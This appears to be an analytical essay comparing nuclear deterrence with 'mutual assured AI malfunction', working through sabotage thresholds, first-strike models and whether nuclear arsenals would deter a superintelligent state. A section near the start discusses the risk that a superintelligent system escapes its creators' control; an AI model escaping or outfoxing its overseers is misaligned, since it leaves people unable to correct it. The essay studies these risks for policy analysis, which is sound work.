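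A RAND analysis of how long a lead in AGI might last contrasts two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and only the speed is uncertain. In the second, AGI differs enough from earlier technologies that the leader could stay ahead permanently. A government that holds the second view might attack a rival's program even if the first view is correct.

### A product that might act against its owner

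Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they have no aims of their own. Even Perimeter, the semi-automatic system the Soviet Union built to order retaliation if an attack cut off its leaders, followed a fixed procedure. Rehman observes that nuclear security means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system "that might outfox its creators". Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a recursion at full speed, they will probably lose control of it.

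The nearest nuclear precedent is the fear among some Manhattan Project scientists, recounted by Hendrycks and colleagues, that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 33,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists could also calculate their risk before the test, whereas nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. A full-scale trial to find out could itself cause that loss of control.

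The danger of losing control of a superintelligent system gives a government a reason to hold back even if no rival threatens it, provided its leaders believe in the danger. It also makes it harder to reassure other states. A state with a nuclear monopoly could keep a promise not to use its bombs, but a state building superintelligence cannot promise good behaviour from a system it may not control. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, even its allies would therefore have cause for alarm. If the system escaped, threats against the state that built it would no longer help, because that state could not bring it back under control.

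## What is held hostage under AI deterrence?

Under MAD, each superpower could kill much of the other's population, whereas under MAIM a state mainly stands to lose a research project. A country can survive that loss, and several critics doubt that the threat of it would stop a government that hoped to gain superintelligence.

### Populations as hostages

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished taking something by force from getting it by threatening to hurt someone. Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict mass harm on the enemy's civilians. A nuclear missile can kill those civilians without their army being defeated first. Each superpower could therefore treat the other's cities as hostages, which it would leave alone as long as the other side did not attack. Such a threat works only if compliance keeps the hostages safe,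 because otherwise the other side has no reason to comply.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, tried to decide how much damage was enough to deter, and called his standard "assured destruction". In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said the United States should assume the worst plausible case and be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society even after absorbing the full weight of a Soviet attack.

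McNamara had put numbers on this in December 1964 in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a top-secret US Department of Defense memorandum to President Johnson. He wrote that killing 25% of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), he at first required the destruction of 25 to 30% of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered this to 20 to 25% and half. He was giving Congress the lower figures by January 1968.

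These numbers were a judgement about what Soviet leaders could not bear. McNamara admitted to Johnson that the question had no precise answer, but he needed a number because the Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how large a force to buy (National Security Archive, 2020). His analysts could at least estimate the damage from an American reply to a Soviet attack. They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of industry, while 200 would kill 21% and destroy 72% (Office of the Historian). The second hundred would thus kill about 15 million more people, fewer than half as many as the first, and further warheads would add even less for their cost.

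Americans were hostages too. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara warned that without the defences he was planning, a Soviet attack in the 1970s could kill over 100 million Americans, half the population. Even if the United States struck first in 1971, he expected 28% of Americans to die, more than the share he had called intolerable for the Soviet Union. In the 1964 memorandum, he calculated that if the United States tried to save at least 80% of its people, the Soviet Union could restore its threat with extra missiles for much less than the American defences would cost.

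### A project as hostage

If a rival sabotaged a state's bid for superintelligence, the state would lose time, and perhaps data centres, but its cities and government would survive. In March 2025 three RAND analysts, Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that the threat of such sabotage might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the analysts' claim that halting an AI program has "essentially the same costs" as suffering a MAIM attack, because the state loses the program either way.

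In Schelling's terms, a superintelligence project is a poor hostage because the state cannot keep it by complying. The Soviet Union could keep its cities by not attacking, but a government that gives up its project under threat loses it anyway, so it might as well continue and find out whether the rival was bluffing.

Sabotage might only delay the project. Abecassis, in an April 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects this because developers watch training closely and can go back to a version from before the damage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. It can also try again after each failure, whereas no government could plan on repeatedly losing its cities to nuclear retaliation. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of being stopped by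 sabotage, a state that could make five attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Abecassis also describes war games about superintelligence in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly, and he had yet to see even missile strikes halt development in a game. The sample is small, as he admits, and the players had no real data centres to lose.

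Still, a delay can decide a race between close rivals. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. If a country is six months ahead and loses eight months to sabotage, it falls into second place and may then face the domination it had hoped to impose. But if each side delays the other by eight months, as the players in the war games tended to, the leader stays ahead.

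A state that is behind has even less to lose. Suppose two states each value victory at 100 and defeat at −100, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. The other state's prospects are then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100, or −60. Sabotage that ended both projects would bring it back to about zero, so it would gladly give up its own project to end the leader's. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, because it cannot otherwise compete. Under MAD, by contrast, a country with fewer missiles would not have come out ahead by sacrificing its own cities to destroy the enemy's.

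This asymmetry partly helps MAIM, because it makes the weaker state's threat easier to believe. But the leader cannot protect its project by threatening the weaker state's project in return, so it would have to threaten something more valuable. If the United States relied on its hints that it might respond to cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, it would be holding cities hostage, as in nuclear deterrence.

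### How likely would sabotage have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the threatened loss. Suppose a state values winning superintelligence at V and would lose W if a rival won instead. A bid costs C, and rivals will sabotage it with probability q. If they do, they may also inflict an added punishment L, such as sanctions or attacks on assets other than AI. A state that races can expect

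(1 − q)V − q(W + L) − C

while a state that abstains can expect −W. Racing stops paying once

q > (V + W − C)/(V + W + L)

The table gives this threshold for a prize of 100 and a project that costs 5.

| Loss if the rival wins | No added punishment (L = 0) | Heavy punishment (L = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| None (W = 0) | 95% | 24% |
| As large as the prize (W = 100) | 97.5% | 39% |
| Ten times the prize (W = 1,000) | 99.5% | 78% |

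Without added punishment, the state should race unless it is almost sure that rivals will stop it, because a failed bid leaves it only 5 worse off than not racing. This fits Abecassis's view that denial may be too weak a threat unless it makes failure almost certain.

The last row points to a deeper difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's project because domination by that rival would be intolerable, which means that W is very large. But the rival also fears being dominated, and the stronger that fear, the more risk it will run to win first. With W at 1,000, even heavy punishment deters it only if sabotage is more likely than not.

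The numbers are invented, and the formula is crude. It assumes that sabotage ends a bid completely, that any state that escapes sabotage wins, and that a state that abstains or loses its project to sabotage is certain to suffer W because its rival then wins. The relevant values are each government's own estimates. RAND likewise frames its mathematical model of the AGI race as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks.

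C covers only money that the state has not yet spent. Once it has paid for the project, C is zero, and without added punishment the threshold rises to 100% whatever the value of W. The RAND objection then applies in full, because the state loses exactly as much by halting as it would through sabotage. The objection is weaker if sabotage would destroy data centres, because a state that gives up its bid can still use them for ordinary business, so their commercial value counts towards L.

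The assumption about W matters most. Suppose the rival would also hold back if the state abstained, but would press on and win if the state raced and lost its project to sabotage. The state would then lose nothing by abstaining, and with W at 100 and no added punishment, the threshold would fall from 97.5% to 47.5%. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Such an offer would deter more than a modest punishment if the United States believed it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists rewards and reassurance, alongside denial and punishment, as ways to dissuade states from attacking each other's AGI projects. Rewards and reassurance could also help persuade a state not to race.

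The prize may also be worth less than it seems. Delaney argues that the United States could achieve most of its aims with both it and China remaining strong, and that the American public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance. If V were only 10 and W zero, a 50% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter.

Abecassis allows that governments may fear failure more than a calculation of averages implies. But this fear adds little deterrence when the loss is small. With W and L both zero, a government that counted losses double would still race until the chance of sabotage reached about 90%.

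Large punishments deter much more strongly. If L were 10,000, representing the destruction of a society, a 1% chance of punishment would be enough to deter a state with W at zero. A nuclear threat can therefore work even when the enemy doubts that anyone would carry it out. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need broader punishment too, and warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

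The danger of escalation also makes the punishment less credible. If rivals that sabotaged a project would inflict the punishment of 300 only one time in ten, the expected punishment would be 30, and the threshold would rise from 24% back to 73%. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If so, China could not easily use the hostages of MAD to stop an American AI project, and the United States could not easily use them to stop a Chinese one.

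A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might escape punishment altogether, because it could then prevent the attack, as Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat of heavy punishment might therefore make a state hurry. A nuclear attacker could not escape punishment by moving quickly, because it still faced a second strike.

### Slowing a bid, or steering it

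Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. Suppose a state keeps racing no matter what its rivals threaten. As the rivals escalate, they say, that state has to spend money on protection instead of research. If it still refuses to negotiate, the others learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would keep racing in the face of such a response.

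Their better argument is that threats can influence how a state builds superintelligence. Rivals could threaten to sabotage an intelligence recursion but leave slower, human-led research alone. Suppose that recursion would be worth 100 to the state and the slower method 80, that each costs 5, and that sabotage of a recursion would ruin the slower project as well. Leaving W and L aside, the slower method becomes the better choice once the chance of sabotage passes 20%. This threshold is much lower than 95% because the state can now protect its slower project by complying, which makes that project a hostage in Schelling's sense.

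This works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart and are willing to leave the slower one alone. A government that fears any foreign superintelligence has little reason to spare a project that would build one a few years later. If the racing state suspects this, it has less reason to choose the slower method.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede a good deal by arguing that slowing and steering are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MAIM as a condition in which no power would dare try for a monopoly. If a state tries anyway and its rivals slow it down, deterrence has already failed. The rivals are then reducing its capability by force, and the value of doing so depends on how much time they gain and what they do with it.

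Delaney counts a delay as useful if it lasts at least six months. That would be enough for a rival six months behind to catch up, but only if nobody sabotaged its project in return. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably fail.

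## Is there an AI counterpart to the second strike?

To deter a rival, a state must be able to carry out its threat even after the rival's most damaging move. In a nuclear standoff, submarines make this possible. In an AI race, that move might be reaching superintelligence first, and it is hard to say how the other state could then retaliate.

### What an attack would leave

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that two nuclear-armed enemies automatically deter each other. His example was the journalist Richard Rovere, who thought that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 nuclear missiles. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood in strong shelters at ten separate places, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving a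 Soviet attack at about one in a million.

Survival is only one of six hurdles he set for a retaliatory weapon. The weapon must also be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its target despite any shelters. A weapon with a 90% chance at each hurdle has only a 53% chance of clearing all six. Missile submarines, then in development, seemed likely to survive well but to have trouble receiving orders, because an enemy could jam their signals or destroy the command centres.

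Wohlstetter feared that the United States might at times in the 1960s be unable to deter an attack. He was too pessimistic, since the government's own secret war studies still projected that American forces would be superior in 1962. But he was right that counting weapons is of little use in judging deterrence without an estimate of how many would survive an attack and reach their targets.

### What could strike back in an AI race?

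One candidate is an AI program that can survive an attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. He would rather the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI systems as part of a wider ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to propose a more resilient AI ecosystem.

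A program like this would survive an attack, as a missile submarine does, but its survival would not hurt the attacker. It would also keep working towards the superintelligence the attacker feared, whereas a submarine on patrol does not bring its owner closer to victory. The program might also be little use against a rival that won the race. A submarine is as deadly a month into a war as on the first day, but an AI program six months behind could soon be years behind if the leader's research sped up. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the usual picture of the race, quotes a popular version of this worry: "You can't suddenly build your own in retaliation".

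Another candidate is sabotage prepared in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja note that preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is already part of the job of military cyber commands. But a state cannot reveal its preparations without helping the rival find and remove them. The preparations can also fail together, because an engineer who repairs one software flaw may defeat every attack that relied on it, whereas an enemy that finds one submarine still has to look for the others. Nikita Lalwani told the 80,000 Hours podcast that retaliatory forces must endure throughout a crisis. A state that expects to lose its means of sabotage has reason to use them early, and submarines were valuable because they removed that kind of pressure.

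States could also rely on forces that have nothing to do with AI, above all their nuclear weapons. These would be a real second strike if they still worked against a superintelligent rival. Fearon expects that they would, but Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts it if the rival's lead is large. Even if they did work, the threat of nuclear retaliation might deter a state from using superintelligence to attack, but a state that only builds superintelligence has not made an attack for its rivals to retaliate against.

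### The price of a first strike

The finance scholar David Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. The attacker pays a cost I to act. With probability π it disarms the enemy and wins a prize V, and otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs it D. If it waits, the peace continues, which counts as zero. Striking breaks even when

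πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

so the prize has to be at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit of value by striking and another 100 if the enemy retaliates. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize for success must be worth about 12 units for the attacker to break even. If the enemy sends enough submarines to sea to cut that chance to 5%, the prize must be worth 1,920. More destructive retaliation also raises the threshold, which is why MAD can work.

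Tan thinks this restraint vanishes in a race to AGI. In his model, π becomes the chance that the new AI is safe, and D the cost of losing control of it. The first state to deploy takes the whole prize if the AI is safe. The loser cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it, and if the AI is not safe, both states suffer D. The two options are therefore worth:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
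- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The loss from the catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

| Chance of success (π) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 20 |

Suppose the prize is 50 and the AI has an even chance of being safe. A state that deploys first can expect to lose 26, but it expects to lose 50 if it lets its rival go first, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 102, and a worse catastrophe would widen it by raising the upper end. He infers that a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race if it only convinced governments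 that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

Overconfidence makes matters worse by giving a government more reason to deploy first. If it believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 49% chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 1 unit. That is enough to offset the downside of acting, so it would deploy even if there were no prize for being first.

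### What if the rival might wait?

Tan's result depends on his assumption that waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case, while in the AI case the rival deploys even if a state waits. If the AI rival also held back, waiting would be worth zero in both cases, and the AI threshold would be the same as the nuclear one.

Most real cases lie in between. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the state waits, and count the outcome as zero if neither deploys. The threshold is then

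V* = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π

With π at 50%, the threshold for the prize is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if it has a 90% chance of deploying, and 52 if it has a 50% chance. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when the rival is certain to deploy, so even a 10% chance that it will hold back makes the necessary prize six times as large.

Nuclear deterrence is less secure than Tan's version suggests, for the same reason. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" and warned that the Soviet Union might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk if it feared an American one. If waiting carried a 40% chance of suffering a first strike that caused a loss of 100, the threshold at even odds would fall from 102 to 22. A secure second strike on both sides therefore helps because each side expects its own attack to fail and has less reason to fear the other's.

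Tan defends his assumption by saying that he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which he says studies the choice before a race begins and finds that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan's assumption may be right for the last days of a race, but it is harder to accept for 2026, because Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

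*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a rival model. In it, two states each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to maximise safety. The paper's formulas imply two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. If the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, each state does better to pause if the other pauses. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each does better to pause even if the other races. Between the two thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

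The higher figure depends on a generous definition of pausing. In the model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating one that races, and any superintelligence it builds is safe. A state that had stopped completely would have no chance of winning. The harm from catastrophe would then cancel out, as it does for Tan, and a state facing a determined racer would do better to race. The lower figure is more robust. If the rival has stopped, a state that races alone creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can deter it.

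Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* challenges the idea that winning would bring a decisive advantage, and *Demonstrating Restraint* models a winner that may choose not to exploit one. But giving the loser a share S of the prize does little by itself to change Tan's result. The threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). At even odds of safety, a quarter share only raises the threshold from 2 to 4, and the share would have to reach 49% to bring it back to 102. Tan may also understate the pressure to race, because he values domination by a rival at zero, while many governments would count it as a heavy loss.

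So how a state expects its rival to behave matters more than how large the catastrophe would be or, within wide limits, how the prize would be divided. A nuclear power that can retaliate even after a first strike has evidence about its rival's behaviour, because it knows the rival would suffer for striking first. A state in an AI race has no such evidence unless some other threat, such as sabotage, would stop a rival that went ahead.

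### Can sabotage deter without retaliation?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can deter as a second strike does. They list seven features that make MAD work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each one. Three concern retaliation. A country under nuclear attack knows who fired, its own forces will very probably survive, and its reply will very probably get through. With AI, an attacker might imitate another country's coding style or use a swarm of autonomous systems with no clear operator. Nobody knows how well a state's means of striking back would survive, or whether an attack on an AI project would succeed. In a RAND crisis exercise about attribution, players advise an American president during a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to trace.

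Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project they saw as an imminent threat without waiting for an attack. They argue that it does not depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an anonymous attack can ruin a project as thoroughly as one whose source is known. Anonymity might even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear reprisals. But they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning fails if the rival's engineers mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical failure. If they recognise it but cannot trace it, their government won't know whose demands to meet and may punish the wrong country.

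Without retaliation, sabotage also has to be far more reliable than a second strike. Sabotage alone adds no punishment, so D in Tan's nuclear formula drops to zero and the necessary prize is I/π. If sabotage works half the time, a prize of 2 is enough to justify the attempt, whereas retaliation that works half the time raises the necessary prize to 102. Sabotage would have to work 99% of the time to deter as strongly.

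## Would nuclear arsenals still deter a state with superintelligence?

A state that lost the race to superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons. The winner might become far richer and better armed, but as long as the loser could retaliate, the winner could not invade without putting its own cities at risk. Without that ability to retaliate, the loser would be at the winner's mercy. *Demonstrating Restraint* counts the leader's advantage as decisive only once the leader has reduced the retaliation it expects to a level it can accept.

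A state that trusts its nuclear arsenal to deter a rival with superintelligence also has less reason to attack that rival's AI project. Suppose a state is sure to lose the race unless it attacks, and an attack would have an even chance of ending the rival's project but a 5% risk of starting a nuclear war. If the war would be a loss of 1,000 on some scale, the attack is worthwhile only if losing the race would be a loss of more than 100. If the state trusts its deterrent, it might expect to lose trade and influence worth 50, and would do better to accept defeat. If it expects to lose its independence, it might put the loss at 1,000, and would attack.

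### How a nuclear deterrent might fail

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast three ways a state with superintelligence might escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all its rival's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons survived.

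Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker might use AI to combine faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. The trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles may be easier to find, because states already collect more satellite images than analysts can study, and AI could search those images for likely locations.

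A missile shield would have to track hundreds of missiles and hit them all within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He thinks AI would threaten command systems mainly through cyberattacks, which might delay retaliation while other weapons hit their targets. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain no longer exists.

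Pimpale argues that expense, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can easily build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. He expects AI to automate most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, and thinks this could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state well ahead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, an interceptor falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

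That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and even that looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, production takes 31 to 51% of spending, and research and overheads take the rest. If AI made research and overheads free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, since they include engineers' pay and overpriced components. Decoys could also restore the missile's cost advantage. If each missile released ten convincing decoys, the defender would need 11 interceptors, costing $1.1 million even at Pimpale's low price, unless it could hit the missile before the decoys were released.

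The speed of progress may be a greater danger than cost. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, bringing a century of progress by 2040. The newest submarines would then face detection methods that their designers had not expected until about fifty years after the boats retired. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and they say nobody can yet reliably project how much AI will speed up science.

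### Fearon's reply

James Fearon argues that nuclear arsenals would still deter in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may credit superintelligence with any power they like, it can defeat every defence and there is nothing to discuss, so Fearon asks what it could not do.

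A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, for example by travelling faster than light. It could not foresee a random choice, such as a general's coin flip in private to decide where to attack. It also could not predict exactly how complex events will turn out, because that would take far too much information. Fearon doubts that it could forecast whether rain will fall in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead.

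These limits protect a submarine less than they seem to. A captain who sets a course by coin flip keeps others from predicting where the submarine will be tomorrow, but a good enough sensor could still detect where it is now.

Fearon's argument about testing is stronger. In a disarming strike, thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. A superintelligence could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about secret forces, and its owner would struggle to tell whether the predicted chance of success was right. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system's locations for every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to risk the country on them.

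A disarming strike would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the enemy has 12 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.2 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 89% |

A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads, and a shield that stopped 90% of them would let 20 through.

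The calculation would understate the attacker's chance of total success if one breakthrough exposed every submarine at once. That chance would then be about the same as the chance that the breakthrough works. But a hidden flaw in the method would let every submarine survive, and the attacker might discover it only after striking.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because states can deliver nuclear bombs by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks American missile defences helped prompt it. States could also hide weapons near their targets in advance. A superintelligence might detect these weapons too, but its owner would have to trust it to find every one.

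Fearon then argues that a state whose arsenal survives can prevail over a stronger opponent if it cares more about the issue in dispute. Without nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers is like a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Superintelligence would make a state much stronger without making it care more about the issue.

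His example is North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It has kept them despite American superiority in warheads and in everything else. The example is good evidence that an arsenal helps a weak state resist pressure, but weaker evidence that it prevents invasion. Nobody invaded North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. During that period it relied on an alliance with China and on artillery within range of Seoul.

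### Does AI help those who hide or those who seek?

Fearon's claim that AI could not find every weapon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* and explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more sensors would make everything visible. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and an analyst needs a theory that the data cannot supply to decide which data to ignore. The second reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor readings, and as readings are added, the work of finding the true arrangement can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer could come far too late to help plan a strike.

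Lin points out that this second result holds for the worst case. Real situations may be easier, and a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. But nearly correct answers are less useful for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle, since an attacker that finds most of the submarines has still failed. The hiding side can also use decoys to make the problem harder, though nothing in computer science guarantees that it will make the problem hard enough.

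Geist also argues that AI would be especially useful to the side that is hiding. That side knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them, while the attacker has to guess. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) gives the example of the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills the screens of an American command centre with missiles that do not exist. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman imagines underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. A state far behind in AI could still protect part of its arsenal with countermeasures that need no advanced technology, such as covering roads with netting or building dummy launchers.

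*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), takes a similar view of hiding and finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move forces when no satellite was overhead. The report also predicts that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers if it lets programmers write software with far fewer flaws. Command systems would then be harder to disable, although an intruder who took over a defender's AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network.

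The third contest is between quantity and quality. The report uses a standard model of combat in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. Under this model, 950 cheap drones, with a strength of 950², or 902,500, would beat 300 fighter jets that are each nine times as effective, with a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A state behind in AI might therefore make up for worse weapons by building more of them, but Pimpale expects the leader to have the cheaper factories. The fourth contest, between central and local command, matters less for disarmament. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies to keep leaving decisions to local units, because those units know things that headquarters doesn't.

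The report adds only a little independent support for Geist, since he is one of its seven authors. It is also about warfare in general, where deception can succeed without hiding everything. Partial concealment favours a nuclear power even more, because it needs to hide only enough weapons to retaliate.

States have not always kept up with rivals' efforts to find their nuclear forces. From the 1960s to the 1980s, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, though the US advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. With AI, much would depend on whether detection improved faster than the other side could adapt. Rivals would notice if a state covered the ocean with new sensors, but they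 might not notice if it became much better at analysing its existing data.

### Partial success and false alarms

An attacker might strike even if it didn't expect to destroy a whole arsenal. If a strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 1,000 large warheads, the remaining 100 could still kill tens of millions of people, by the estimates of McNamara's analysts. Most academic theorists therefore think such a strike would be pointless. Others, whose view has long influenced American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They think being able to limit the damage makes a country's threats more believable, and AI could strengthen their case.

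Fearon accepts that AI might improve the odds that a first strike would succeed. He doubts that this would lead to a planned attack, but he sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to strike. States would try to protect their weapons, which might cause an arms race. Some precautions would make accidents more likely. For instance, if a government worried that a cyberattack would cut off communication with its submarines, it might let lower-ranking officers launch their missiles.

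Deterrence could weaken even without a working method of disarmament. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the impression that an enemy could find a state's nuclear weapons might undermine MAD, and Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries could make states quick to fire. Pimpale expects governments to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, well before any rival had finished building the satellites and interceptors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states that trust their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, the outcome he wants to avoid could still happen unless governments believe him.

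Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. A government that suspects half the submarines it is tracking are decoys has less reason to risk a first strike. Rehman thinks widespread deception could encourage arms races while making a surprise attack less attractive.

### Can people know what a superintelligence could not do?

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to judge the limits of something far cleverer than they are. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

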